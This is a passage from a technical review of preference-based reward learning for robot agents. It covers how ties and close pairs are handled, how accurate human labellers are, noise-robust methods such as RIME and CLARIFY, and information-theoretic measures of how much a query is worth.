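
1. The teacher answers 50 randomly chosen queries.
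2. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns each clip into 16 numbers. These numbers, called an embedding, place the clip at a point in a 16-dimensional space. A second network has to reconstruct the clip's actions from them, so the embedding must keep some detail of what happened.
3. An "ambiguity loss" pushes two clips' points apart if the teacher chose a winner and pulls them together if the teacher skipped the pair.
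4. A "quadrilateral loss" uses the winners and losers of two different queries to arrange the points by quality.
5. The software measures the distance between the points in each candidate pair. From the answers so far, it estimates how often the teacher can choose a winner at that distance, and it favours distances where clear answers are common.
6. Among the pairs that remain, it queries those on which the reward models disagree most. It then retrains the networks and repeats the process until the budget runs out, after 1,000 queries for the robot-arm tasks.

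The ambiguity loss ignores which clip won, and on its own it can squeeze all the similar clips into one point. The quadrilateral loss prevents this. Write $w$ and $l$ for the points of the winner and loser of one query, and $w'$ and $l'$ for those of another. Training makes the following quantity as large as it can:

$$\|w-l'\| + \|w'-l\| - \|w-w'\| - \|l-l'\|.$$

The double bars mean distance. Winners end up close to other winners and far from the losers of other queries.

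If the clips lie along a line in order of quality, the quantity is never negative, even when the winner of one query is worse than the loser of the other. For example, if a clip at 2 beats one at 1 and a clip at 9 beats one at 8, the quantity is $6+8-7-7=0$, so this combination neither supports nor opposes the correct order. If a clip at 5 beats one at 1 and a clip at 6 beats one at 2, it is $3+5-1-1=6$, which is twice the length of the stretch that the two pairs share. Combining queries also produces more training examples, since 1,000 clear answers give about 500,000 combinations.

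Suppose that in step 5 the teacher can choose a winner for 80% of pairs at one distance, 60% at a second and 40% at a third, and that there are no other distances. The selection formula would then be about 13 times as likely to keep a pair from the first distance as one from the third.

### CLARIFY's results

The simulated teacher skipped a pair if the clips' true totals differed by less than a set fraction of an average clip's total. Agents trained with CLARIFY had the best average result of the six methods compared on all nine tasks when the fraction was 0.5, and on eight when it was 0.7. For four of the tasks at 0.5, the table compares CLARIFY with OPRL, a method that queries the pairs its reward models disagree on most.

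| Task | Clear answers, CLARIFY | Clear answers, OPRL | Result, CLARIFY | Result, OPRL | Result with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a dial | 76% | 32% | 77.5% success | 57.3% success | 76.5% success |
| Hammer a nail | 63% | 13% | 26.8% success | 14.8% success | 72.0% success |
| Sweep an object into a target area | 69% | 26% | 68.0% success | 61.0% success | 79.4% success |
| Walk on two legs | 47% | 16% | return of 796 | return of 646 | return of 830 |

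Clear answers alone don't explain these results. OPRL seems to have learned more from fewer usable labels than a plain reward model tested alongside it. On the hammer task, the plain model got clear answers to 50% of its queries, about four times OPRL's share, but its agents almost never succeeded. On the walking task, it got clear answers to 36% of its queries, compared with OPRL's 16%, but its agents earned half OPRL's return.

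CLARIFY also did worse when it chose only the pairs most likely to be clear. Success fell from 77.5% to 61.3% on the dial task and from 68.0% to 48.6% on the sweeping task. The team thinks the chosen queries had become too similar to one another. This matches what Kadokawa and colleagues found when they strongly favoured easy pairs.

For a test with human labelers, the researchers themselves watched 1.5-second clips of the walking robot and answered 100 queries in each of three runs per method.

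| Measure | CLARIFY | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Queries with a clear answer | 63% | 53% |
| Clear answers that matched the true reward | 87% | 67% |
| Return of the trained agent | 421 | 266 |

Out of every 100 queries, CLARIFY produced about 55 correct labels and 8 wrong ones, while OPRL produced 36 correct and 18 wrong. This is good evidence that easier pairs give better labels, although it comes from a few runs on one task, with labellers who already knew the task well.

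None of these experiments compares dropping ties with keeping them. LiRE, one of the other methods, is designed to use near-ties, which it normally labels 0.5, but Mu and colleagues discarded those labels in their tests.

### What dropping ties does to the reward

Suppose people have a tie key, but the team discards the ties and fits a Bradley–Terry model to the remaining answers. Under Davidson's model, the tie key leaves the odds between the other two answers unchanged, so the learned gap is right. Under the Rao–Kupper model, the key raises the odds of a right answer, so people look more certain than they are and the learned gap becomes

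$$\hat\Delta = \log\frac{P_{\text{first}}}{P_{\text{second}}} = \log\frac{1+\theta e^{\Delta}}{1+\theta e^{-\Delta}}.$$

The table again uses $\theta=3$.

| True gap | Share of answers kept | Learned gap, ties dropped | Learned gap, half-half labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52% | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 58% | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.80 | 1.61 |
| 4 | 95% | 5.05 | 3.51 |

Dropping ties exaggerates the gaps between clips' scores by up to $\log 3$, or about 1.10, whereas the half-half label shrinks them. The better clip still scores higher. But dropping ties exaggerates small gaps the most relative to their size, so after rescaling, the agent would get too much reward for small improvements compared with large ones.

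The second column shows how leaving ties out skews the data towards large gaps. If a team starts with equal numbers of pairs at gaps of 0 and 4, it keeps nearly twice as many pairs at 4 as at 0. The skew probably hurts most late in training, when a skilled agent's clips look alike and the reward model has to make fine distinctions.

Leaving out ties also removes the only direct evidence that two behaviours are equally good, so the gap between two clips that people always call equal depends on chance and on how the network generalises from other pairs. In the Cambridge translation experiment, the model trained only on clear pairs gave large gaps to many tied translations. A team that also drops near-ties from its test data won't notice the problem, and its accuracy will look better because the hard cases are gone.

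### Whether clear pairs can fill the gap

One argument for dropping ties is that clear pairs also constrain the clips between them. A small experiment by Mu and colleagues supports this. They gave 1,000 points hidden values between 0 and 1, treated any two values less than 0.3 apart as too similar to compare, and trained an embedding with the quadrilateral loss, which uses only clear pairs. The embedding still ordered the points smoothly from low to high.

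Leaving ties out works because points that are close in value have different records against distant points. A point worth 0.55 beats everything below 0.25 and loses to everything above 0.85, so it wins 25 of every 40 clear comparisons. A point worth 0.50 wins 20 of every 40. Their records show which is better even though nobody compared them directly, and two points of equal value would have the same record.

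However, a clip in a real dataset usually appears in only a few queries, so the reward model has to estimate the clip's value from similar clips. The clear pairs therefore need to cover many kinds of behaviour, which is harder if only the easiest pairs are chosen.

Indirect evidence is also less precise. Suppose clips A and C each beat clip B 88% of the time, so both score 2 above B. After 100 comparisons of A with B and 100 of C with B, the estimated gap between A and C has a standard error of about 0.44. With 200 direct forced choices between A and C, the standard error would be about 0.14 if the choices followed the Bradley–Terry rule. If people picked A and C over B every time, the comparisons with B would not show which of the two is better.

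Feng et al. (2025), in *Comparing Comparisons*, propose "distinguishability queries", in which people judge which of two pairs of clips is easier to tell apart. The other pair probably has the smaller gap between its clips, so the answer recovers some of the information lost when a tie is dropped. They report that the method could speed up learning and make labelling easier, particularly in classical control tasks where the strength of a preference matters.

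## How reliable the labels are

Teams leave out close pairs because they expect people to mislabel them. Researchers can check this on simulated tasks that already have a true reward. They show people pairs of clips and count how often they choose the clip that earned more reward. Some also show the same pairs to several people to see whether they agree.

### Accuracy and the reward gap

Before building *S-EPOA*, Mu and colleagues tested how the reward gap between two clips affects labelling accuracy. They knew the tasks well and labelled 1.5-second clips of simulated robots themselves, answering 60 queries at each gap size. Their answers matched the true reward less often as the gap shrank. In a second test, they gave 20 answers in each of three runs for *S-EPOA* and three other methods, and matched the true reward more often on the pairs *S-EPOA* had chosen.

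Sixty answers are enough to show the fall in accuracy, but not to estimate the rates precisely. If people are right 80% of the time at some gap, a sample of 60 has a standard error of about five points. The test also reveals little about rare mistakes on obvious pairs, because someone who gets 5% of them wrong would still answer all 60 correctly about one time in twenty.

Kadokawa and colleagues gave five people the same 105 queries about a four-legged robot. The researchers had trained 25 policies, one for each combination of five body heights and five tilts. Each query showed videos of two policies alongside a reference video of the target behaviour, a height of 45 cm with no tilt. Participants chose the policy closer to the reference or answered "Can't decide". They had to consider both height and tilt but could weigh them as they liked.

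The team scored each policy's errors to decide which answer was correct. They divided the height error by its allowed range of 40 cm and the tilt error by its allowed range of 20 degrees, then added the two fractions and divided by $\sqrt2$. The gap between two policies is the difference between their scores. A robot that is 8 cm too low is 0.14 worse than a perfect one, and a robot that is 16 cm too low and tilted by 4 degrees is 0.42 worse.

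For the most similar pairs, about 60% of the answers were "Can't decide". When people did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every gap, and always right when the gap exceeded 0.3. Some people still answered "Can't decide" at gaps between 0.3 and 0.4, but nobody did above 0.4.

The "Can't decide" button kept many wrong labels out of the data. People couldn't decide on 60% of the closest pairs. If they had been forced to choose and had guessed on those, their overall accuracy on the closest pairs would have been about 62%, assuming they got 80% of the others right.

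Some of those undecided answers were probably correct. A robot that is 8 cm too high and one that is 8 cm too low look very different, but they are equally far from the target. Some answers marked wrong may reflect a different weighting, since a participant who cared mostly about tilt would sometimes disagree with a formula that weights height and tilt equally. The reference video made the task easier than ordinary labelling, in which people have to remember what they are looking for.

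### Agreement between people

For *AlignDiff*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected labels on a much larger scale, paying 100 crowd workers to label 4,000 pairs of three-second clips for each of three simulated robots. Workers answered a separate question about each attribute, such as which robot moved faster or looked more human, and could answer "left", "right" or "equal".

The simulator records the speed and torso height of a two-legged robot called Walker, so the team could check workers' answers about them. To see whether workers agreed with one another, the team asked some of them to come back, and three labeled the same 100 pairs. The team counted a pair as an agreement only when all three gave the same answer.

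| Attribute | Matches the simulator, ties counted | Matches the simulator, ties excluded | All three agree, ties counted | All three agree, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 85.6% | 97.0% | 84% | 99% |
| Torso height | 84.3% | 98.2% | 77% | 91% |
| Stride length | – | – | 81% | 93% |
| Preference for one leg | – | – | 79% | 97% |
| Looking human | – | – | 72% | 86% |

Most of the apparent errors were ties. Two simulated speeds are almost never exactly the same, so an "equal" answer nearly always counts as a mismatch. If every "equal" answer counted as one, workers called about 12% of pairs equal in speed and picked the slower robot in 2.7%. For torso height, they called 14% equal and picked the lower robot in 1.6%. The instructions had told workers to answer "equal" when they could not see which torso was higher.

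The higher figures measure how often a stated preference is right, which is the accuracy that matters to a team that discards ties. They don't measure how accurate people would be if they had to choose on every pair, because excluding ties removes the hardest pairs.

Unanimity among three people is a stricter standard than agreement between two. If only "left" and "right" answers remain, three people who are not unanimous split two to one, so one of the three pairs still agrees. A unanimity rate of 86% therefore means that two people agree about 91% of the time on average. However, the three workers who volunteered to come back may have been more careful than the rest.

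The three agreed least on which robot looked more human, the vaguest of the questions. Dong and colleagues trained a model to predict the crowd's answers and tested it on 800 labels it had not seen. When they cut the training labels from 3,200 to 800, the model's accuracy stayed at about 92% for speed but fell from 88% to 79% for looking human. Teams that ask vaguer questions probably need more answers.

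People do not always agree with themselves, either. In the FARPLS study, labelers using the plain page gave the same answer to only 79% of repeated pairs.

For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected crowdsourced labels for 30 tasks and filtered them twice to remove noisy ones. Agents trained on the filtered labels performed about as well as agents trained on carefully designed rewards, so crowds can supply usable labels, at least with this much filtering.

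For comparison, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that people flip 5% to 20% of preference labels for language-model answers. If two people make mistakes independently, they would agree on about 90% of pairs at a 5% error rate and 68% at 20%. Pairs of *AlignDiff* workers agreed on 91% to 99% once ties were excluded, so agreement on short clips judged on one narrow question compares well with agreement on chatbot answers. This makes sense because which robot moved faster is a matter of fact, while which answer is more helpful often depends on the reader. In both cases, agreement drops when the two items are alike, as Meta's team found with its *Llama 2* annotators.

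### Human labels against computed ones

Researchers can also judge labels by how well they train an agent. Christiano and colleagues compared their contractors' labels with those of a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. On the simulated robots, they used 700 human labels and 350, 700 or 1,400 computed ones. Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as efficient as computed labels to equally efficient. On most Atari games, 5,500 human labels did about as well as 5,500 computed labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 computed labels.

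The team suggested that the shortfall on Atari came from contractors' mistakes, inconsistency between contractors labelling the same run, and an uneven pace of labelling. The uneven pace could leave too many labels covering a narrow range of the agent's behaviour, which would make them less useful even if every label were correct.

To estimate roughly what error rate would explain the whole shortfall, suppose people flip a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels at random. The average label then favours the better clip only $1-2\varepsilon$ times as strongly, so averaging out the noise takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels.

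| Share of labels flipped | Labels needed for each correct label |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 1.6 |
| 15% | 2.0 |
| 20% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 6.3 |
| 40% | 25 |

By this estimate, contractors who were half as efficient as the program flipped about 15% of their labels, and those whose 5,500 labels were as useful as 3,300 computed ones flipped about 11%. The true error rates were probably lower, because inconsistency and uneven pace also made the labels less useful.

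On two tasks, human labels did better than the true reward. On Ant, telling contractors to prefer an upright robot helped more than the true reward's own bonus for staying upright. In the racing game Enduro, an agent acting at random rarely passes another car, so it seldom earns points to learn from. Contractors tended to favor any progress towards passing a car, and an agent trained on their labels did better than one trained by the same kind of algorithm on the game's score. In both cases the labels helped most where they departed from the true reward, so a label that contradicts the true reward isn't necessarily bad.

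Later work also found that human and computed labels behave differently. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, An, Zuo and colleagues (2023) trained agents on both kinds of label using three methods. Two methods gave similar results with either kind, but the third did much worse with computed labels. An and colleagues concluded that researchers should not treat the two kinds as interchangeable. A difference in one of three methods is weak evidence, but it fits a direct comparison by Changyeon Kim and colleagues. According to Yuan and colleagues, that comparison found high rates of disagreement between human and computed labels.

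Human labels can contradict the true reward more often than the 50% expected from random guessing. Yang and colleagues, whose method trains an agent from preferences without fitting a reward model, report contradiction rates of 60% and 55% on two tasks in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen.

On the same two tasks, An and colleagues' agents scored 76 and 75 after training on human labels, while the better of two standard algorithms scored 54 and 51 with the true reward. The higher scores may not mean that the human labels were better than the reward, because An and colleagues' method might do well on these tasks even with poor labels. The recorded data include human demonstrations, and the method penalises a policy for straying far from the recorded behaviour.

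Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, asked five students from unrelated subjects to teach Hopper to do backflips, telling them only the goal. Nearly 40% of the students' labels disagreed with the backflip reward that the 2017 team had written by hand.

That hand-written reward is a questionable standard for judging the labels, because the team that wrote it preferred the flip trained from human comparisons. The students gave only 100 labels. If a random 40% had been wrong, the whole set would have been about as informative as four correct labels, yet the agent learned to do consecutive backflips. The training method was designed to cope with wrong labels, which must have helped. Even so, many of the "errors" were probably differences of taste or choices between clips that were about equally good.

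### What kind of mistakes people make

In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of a mistake approaches zero as the reward gap grows. Christiano and colleagues (2017) also used a 10% lapse rate for every pair, but did not report measuring it.

Both tests that varied the gap support the idea that people make fewer mistakes as it widens. They also suggest that people judge close pairs better than some simulated teachers do. The simulated teacher that Mu and colleagues used for *S-EPOA* picks at random whenever the gap is below a threshold, but Kadokawa and colleagues' participants were right more than 80% of the time on the closest pairs for which they gave a preference.

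The evidence for a 10% lapse rate is weaker. At that rate, 5% of answers to obvious pairs would be wrong. Kadokawa and colleagues' five participants gave 525 answers. If a fifth of those answers concerned pairs with a gap above 0.3, the participants would have made about five mistakes on them, and the chance of seeing none would be less than 1%.

The *AlignDiff* labels also give an upper limit on the share of careless answers. A careless worker who presses one of three keys at random chooses the wrong robot a third of the time. Wrong preferences made up 2.7% of the speed labels and 1.6% of the height labels, so at most about 8% of the speed answers and 5% of the height answers were careless. The real shares must be lower if any of the mistakes came from close pairs.

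The data therefore support a model in which mistakes become rarer as the gap between clips grows, plus a lapse rate of a few per cent. Keeping a small lapse rate is sensible because it has little downside and limits the damage from a rare slip on an obvious pair. A higher rate might still suit contractors who answer every three to five seconds for hours, since Kadokawa and colleagues' participants took about seven seconds per answer and had only 105 queries.

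Neither kind of mistake can explain the contradiction rates on the pen tasks. Under both models, people choose the better clip at least half the time, so the expected rate of contradiction never exceeds 50%. An and colleagues used only 100 to 500 human labels per task, so a rate of 55% could be chance, but 60% is harder to explain that way. More likely, people were judging something other than the reward, in which case collecting more labels would not make the labels agree with the reward more often.

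### Detecting wrong labels with RIME

Cheng and colleagues designed RIME to train a reward model while some labels are wrong. It builds on PEBBLE, and relies on the observation that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual mistakes. A label that still has a high loss after some training is therefore more likely to be wrong. The method has four steps:

1. Before any labels arrive, the agent explores, earning a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The reward model learns to predict this bonus, so it doesn't start from random values.
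2. Once labels arrive, the software computes the loss on each one. If the loss is below a moving threshold, the label counts as trustworthy and the reward model trains on it.
3. If the loss is above 6.9, the software reverses the label and trains on the opposite preference. A loss that high means that the reward model gives the teacher's answer a probability below one in a thousand.
4. The software leaves out labels whose loss falls between the two limits.

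The threshold in step 2 comes from a short argument. Suppose the loss on correct labels is never more than $\rho$. The reward model then gives the correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, so the wrong answer gets at most $1-e^{-\rho}$, and a flipped label has a loss of at least

$$-\log(1-e^{-\rho}) \approx -\log\rho + \tfrac{\rho}{2}.$$

The software takes $\rho$ from the highest loss among the labels it trusted in the previous update. It calculates a threshold from $\rho$ and adds a margin, which is the standard deviation of the losses multiplied by a number that falls from 3 to 1 during training. If $\rho$ is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.4, the threshold falls from 2.55 to 1.75. The software therefore rejects only labels to which the reward model gives a probability below 8% at first, and below 17% later. The wide margin early on protects correct labels about new kinds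 of behaviour, which the reward model may not yet predict well.

The filter can't catch mistakes on close pairs. If the reward model rates two clips equally, the loss is 0.69 whichever clip the teacher chose, so it can't distinguish a wrong label from a right one. The filter is therefore better suited to mistakes on obvious pairs, and the team tested it mainly with a simulated teacher that flips labels at the same rate however close the two clips are in reward. When Mu and colleagues used a teacher that made mistakes only on close pairs, *S-EPOA* outperformed the methods it was compared with, including RIME, on most tasks.

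RIME subtracts 0.69, the lowest loss a tie can have, from each tie's loss, so a tie between clips that the reward model rates as equal has a loss of zero and passes the filter. Reversing a half-half label leaves it unchanged, so by the published formulas, a tie between clips rated more than about 15 apart goes back into training at full weight, while a tie between clips rated moderately far apart is left out. This probably matters little in practice, since RIME scored 955 on the Walker task with a simulated teacher that reported ties and 959 with one that made no mistakes.

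### How well the filter works

Cheng and colleagues also combined PEBBLE with each of four established ways of handling wrong labels and compared these versions with RIME, using a teacher that flipped 30% of its labels. The first two columns of the table are returns on walking tasks, and the last two are success rates.

| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Press a button | Hammer a nail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
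| PEBBLE alone | 431 | 125 | 22.0% | 8.6% |
| Drop the labels with the highest loss | 572 | 295 | 74.1% | 37.6% |
| Mean absolute error loss | 453 | 246 | 71.2% | 17.8% |
| Truncated cross-entropy loss | 548 | 234 | 36.0% | 20.2% |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 27.8% | 4.2% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80.0% | 58.5% |

RIME had the best average on all four tasks, but its results varied widely between runs, and on two tasks it did only slightly better than dropping the worst-fitting labels. Dropping labels had some advantage in this test because the method could remove up to 30% of them, exactly the share the teacher had flipped, and that share would be unknown for a real crowd.

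Label smoothing hardly helped. It replaces each label $y$ with $0.9y + 0.05$, which is the same as treating every answer as 90% preference and 10% tie. This limits how far apart the reward model can rate any two clips, but a wrong label still has a strong effect on training when the model rates the clips far apart. The 2017 lapse rate, which the comparison did not include, limits that effect by adjusting the prediction instead of the label.

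Wrong labels did the most harm to methods designed to need fewer labels. Averaged over five error rates of up to 30%, PEBBLE scored 692 on Walker and RIME scored 838. SURF, which automatically labels extra pairs when the reward model is confident, scored 211. If the reward model learns errors from wrong labels, it can then add many more wrong labels.

RIME still needed many more labels as the error rate rose. With 500 labels on Walker, it scored 909 when the teacher flipped 10% of them, 806 at 20% and 493 at 30%. Doubling the number of labels at 30% raised the score to 741. This roughly fits the earlier calculation, in which the number of labels needed more than doubles between 20% and 30%. The experiments also used far more labels than people usually provide. The hammer task with 30% of labels flipped used 80,000, which would take one person almost 90 hours at four seconds each.

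The team also removed RIME's parts one at a time. On Walker at a 30% error rate, the full method scored 741, compared with 457 without the early training on the exploration bonus and 492 without the filter. The filter checks labels against the reward model's predictions, so it needs a reward model that is already partly trained. On the button task, reversing the most suspicious labels in addition to filtering raised success from 51% to 80%.

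The same dependence is the method's main weakness with real people. RIME keeps answers that fit what the reward model has already learned. If a person cares about something the reward model scores wrongly, RIME may discard that person's answers or even train on their opposites. In the simulations, every surprising label on an obvious pair was a mistake, but that would not be true of labels like those for the pen tasks. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that real human noise may differ from simulated noise and that their method has several settings to tune.

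### Other ways of coping with wrong labels

Some researchers use more reward models or other sources of information. *TREND* (2025) reports that up to 40% of the labels from a vision-language model can be wrong. Its method trains three reward models together and gives the agent a few expert demonstrations. The paper reports that this improved success at opening a drawer by more than 40%. Demonstrations give the agent evidence that doesn't depend on the labels, but someone must be able to perform the task.

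*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) reviews other approaches to unreliable labels and their drawbacks. One builds an encoder and decoder into the reward network to reduce the influence of outlying preferences. Cheng and colleagues note that it needed about 100 times as many labels as their own experiments. Another approach, mixup, trains on blends of existing preferences. It creates artificial ties, since an even blend of a preference for the first clip and a preference for the second has the label 0.5. Mixup requires no extra training stage, but a wrong label can affect every blend that includes it. The 2025 paper's own method is meant to stay reliable without identifying which labels are wrong or assuming how often people make mistakes.

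A team that already knows the error rate can correct the loss directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives this correction for training language models, and it works the same way for the Bradley–Terry loss. If people flip a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels, the corrected loss is

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{label}) - \varepsilon\,L(\text{reversed label})}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

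Averaged over the random flips, this corrected loss equals the loss on the correct labels. When the teacher prefers the first clip, the reversed label's loss is larger by the gap $\Delta$, so the formula simplifies to the ordinary loss minus $\varepsilon\Delta/(1-2\varepsilon)$. At an error rate of 10%, each label adds a slope of 0.125 that pushes the two clips' scores apart, however far apart they already are. This offsets the effect of wrong labels on other pairs, but the loss for a single label has no lower limit. With few labels per kind of behaviour, something else, such as a penalty on large network weights, has to stop the gaps from growing.

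The correction leaves ties unchanged, because reversing a tie gives the same label. It also assumes a single error rate for every pair. If people make most of their mistakes on close pairs, as the experiments on clips suggest, a rate measured over the whole dataset would be too high for the obvious pairs and would push the predicted rewards of their two clips too far apart.

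## How much a label tells the reward model

A correct label can add almost no information. If a teacher has already preferred a walking robot to a fallen one a hundred times, one more such answer barely changes the reward model. Many teams discard ties, partly because a tie can seem like the least informative answer. Information theory offers a way to check this by measuring how much information each answer provides.

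### Measuring an answer in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain an answer is. If the possible answers have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A toss that comes up heads 95% of the time has 0.29 bits, and one whose outcome is certain has none.

The value of a query is the mutual information between the reward and the answer, meaning the average drop in the learner's uncertainty about the reward once it has the answer. The same quantity has a second form that is easier to work with:

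$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{reward}}\bigl[H(\text{answer}\mid\text{reward})\bigr].$$

Here $H(\text{answer})$ is the learner's uncertainty about what the teacher will say. Software computes it from the average prediction of the reward functions that still fit the earlier labels. The subtracted term is the teacher's uncertainty, which would remain even if the learner knew the teacher's reward exactly, because people hesitate and make mistakes over close pairs. A good query is one that the learner can't predict but the teacher can answer with confidence.

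A query can give the learner no more information than the entropy of its answers. With two possible answers, the maximum is 1 bit, reached only when the learner considers both equally likely and the teacher never errs. With three, the maximum is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, say reward learning needs many comparisons because of the one-bit limit. To identify one reward function among 1,000 candidates with certainty, a learner needs at least ten error-free two-way answers or seven error-free three-way answers.

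Other kinds of evidence can be much more informative than a comparison. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, gave a learner one demonstration and then ten comparisons from a simulated user. Without the demonstration, the learner needed 30 comparisons to do as well on a driving task, 35 on a lunar lander and 20 on a robot arm, so the demonstration saved 10 to 25 comparisons. On the robot arm, three demonstrations were worse than one, probably because good demonstrations are hard to give there.

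A model with more to learn needs far more comparisons. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) used comparisons of imagined clips to train a world model, which predicts what happens next in an environment. A program labeled each pair by checking which clip was closer to the real dynamics. Even so, they needed about a million labels to reach an error comparable to the error from training on 1,000 recorded steps of the real environment.

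### A worked example

Suppose the reward gap $\Delta$ between two clips is equally likely to be −3, 0 or 3. The teacher can declare a tie and answers according to Rao and Kupper's model with $\theta=3$, so clips with equal reward tie half the time.

| Reward gap Δ | First | Tie | Second | Teacher's own uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
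| 3 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.92 |

Before seeing a label, the learner predicts the three possible answers with the probabilities in the bottom row, which have an entropy of 1.56 bits. Subtracting the teacher's average uncertainty of 0.92 bits shows that a label gives the learner 0.64 bits of information on average, about 40% of the 1.58-bit maximum for three answers.

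In this example, a tie raises the probability that the clips are equal from 33% to 69%, which removes 0.38 bits of uncertainty. A preference removes 0.72 bits, so a tie gives the reward model about half as much information.

If the teacher had no tie key and tossed a coin whenever they would have pressed it, the better of two clips with a gap of 3 would win 93% of the time, and equal clips would split evenly. The learner's uncertainty about the answer would be exactly 1 bit and the teacher's would average 0.59 bits, so each answer would give the learner 0.41 bits. The learner would need roughly 50% more queries to learn as much as with the tie key.

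The example gives a value to other ways of handling ties too.

| What happens to a tie | Bits per query |
|---|---|
| The teacher reports it and the learner models it as a third answer | 0.64 |
| The teacher reports it and the learner discards it | 0.55 |
| There is no tie key, and the teacher goes by whatever small difference they sense | 0.48 |
| There is no tie key, and the teacher tosses a coin | 0.41 |

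Discarding ties works better than forcing a choice here because forced choices on ties are coin tosses that can't be distinguished from real preferences in the data. The 0.55 applies when the learner uses Rao and Kupper's probabilities for the answers it keeps. A plain Bradley–Terry loss would exaggerate the gaps. The half-half label has no row of its own because its loss keeps ties in the data but uses a model in which ties cannot happen.

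The ranking of the top and bottom rows doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. If people break ties at random, as Liu and colleagues assume, anyone with the three-way answers could produce the forced choices by tossing a coin for each tie. The coin tosses add no information about the reward, so a forced choice can't be more informative than a three-way answer.

### When a forced choice could tell more

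When people must choose between clips they would have called a tie, their guesses may be better than chance. In Rao and Kupper's model, a judge still senses a small difference below the threshold for declaring a tie. If people's guesses follow that difference, their forced choices contain some information about which clip is better, which a tie label would have left out.

How readily people call clips equal determines whether this outweighs the loss of the tie. The next table covers pairs where one clip is better by exactly 1 and each is equally likely to be the better one.

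| How often equal clips tie | Bits with a tie key | Bits without one, informed guesses | Bits without one, coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 67% | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 80% | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

With informed guesses, a forced choice gives more information than a choice with a tie key only if people press that key very often. For tiny gaps, the information is proportional to $2\theta^2/(1+\theta)^3$ with a tie key and to $\tfrac14$ without one. The two are equal at $\theta = 2+\sqrt5 \approx 4.2$, where people call equal clips a tie 62% of the time. Kadokawa and colleagues' participants were close to that point, answering "Can't decide" on about 60% of the closest pairs.

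A team could also ask people who report a tie which clip they lean towards. In the 50% row this raises the value from 0.18 bits to 0.19, which may not be worth the extra seconds.

Psychophysicists, who measure how small a difference people can detect, have studied guessing much more closely than reward-learning researchers have. Many of them regard forced choice as the best way to measure a threshold, because the result doesn't depend on the observer's own standard for reporting a difference. However, *Are you sure?* points out that a guess between two options has a 50% chance of being correct, so experimenters typically need 30 to 40 trials to estimate one threshold.

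García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017) argue in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* that uncertain observers guess with a bias, so the results mix what people perceived with how they tend to guess. They say that letting observers report indecision should fix this. Their model assumes a zone of uncertainty in which the guess does not depend on the evidence.

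*Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* reports a test of that assumption on 19 datasets, selected because the observers' choices were clearly biased. A model in which people always use the evidence but shift their cut-off fitted better than the indecision model in nearly every case, and better than a simpler version of the indecision model in all 19. This suggests that guesses carry some information, but the evidence is indirect and comes from biased observers making simple judgements about clockwise and anticlockwise stimuli.

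To test whether people have real preferences between clips they mark as tied, a researcher could show the tied pairs again later without the tie key and count how often people choose the clip with the higher true reward. A rate above 50% would mean that they do.

### Why volume removal favours identical clips

Software can estimate how useful a query will be before anyone answers it, then select the most useful one. In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues showed that volume removal, then a popular method for this in robotics, rates a pair of identical clips as the best possible query.

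In this setting, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars. The software keeps a sample of candidate weightings that fit the answers so far. After each new answer, it multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability of that answer under that candidate. Volume removal picks the query expected to remove the most total weight.

Let $\bar p$ be the average probability that the candidates give to "first". The answer "first" has probability $\bar p$ and removes a share $1-\bar p$ of the candidates' total weight. Adding the matching term for "second" gives an expected removal of $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$, which is largest when $\bar p = \tfrac12$. A query with two identical clips gets this maximum score, because every candidate predicts exactly one half. But either answer halves every candidate's weight, so the robot learns nothing because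 their relative weights stay the same.

Volume removal gives the same score to a pair of identical clips and to a query on which half the candidate reward functions are certain of "first" and the other half are certain of "second", because the score depends only on the average prediction. The answer to the second query gives a full bit of information. Information gain, which is the expected mutual information, subtracts the teacher's own uncertainty and so scores the identical pair at zero.

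The next table compares these rules with the disagreement rule that many reward-learning systems use and with entropy sampling, which picks the pairs whose average prediction is most uncertain.

| Three reward models' probabilities for "first" | Volume removal | Entropy | Disagreement (variance) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
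| 0.02, 0.50, 0.98 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |

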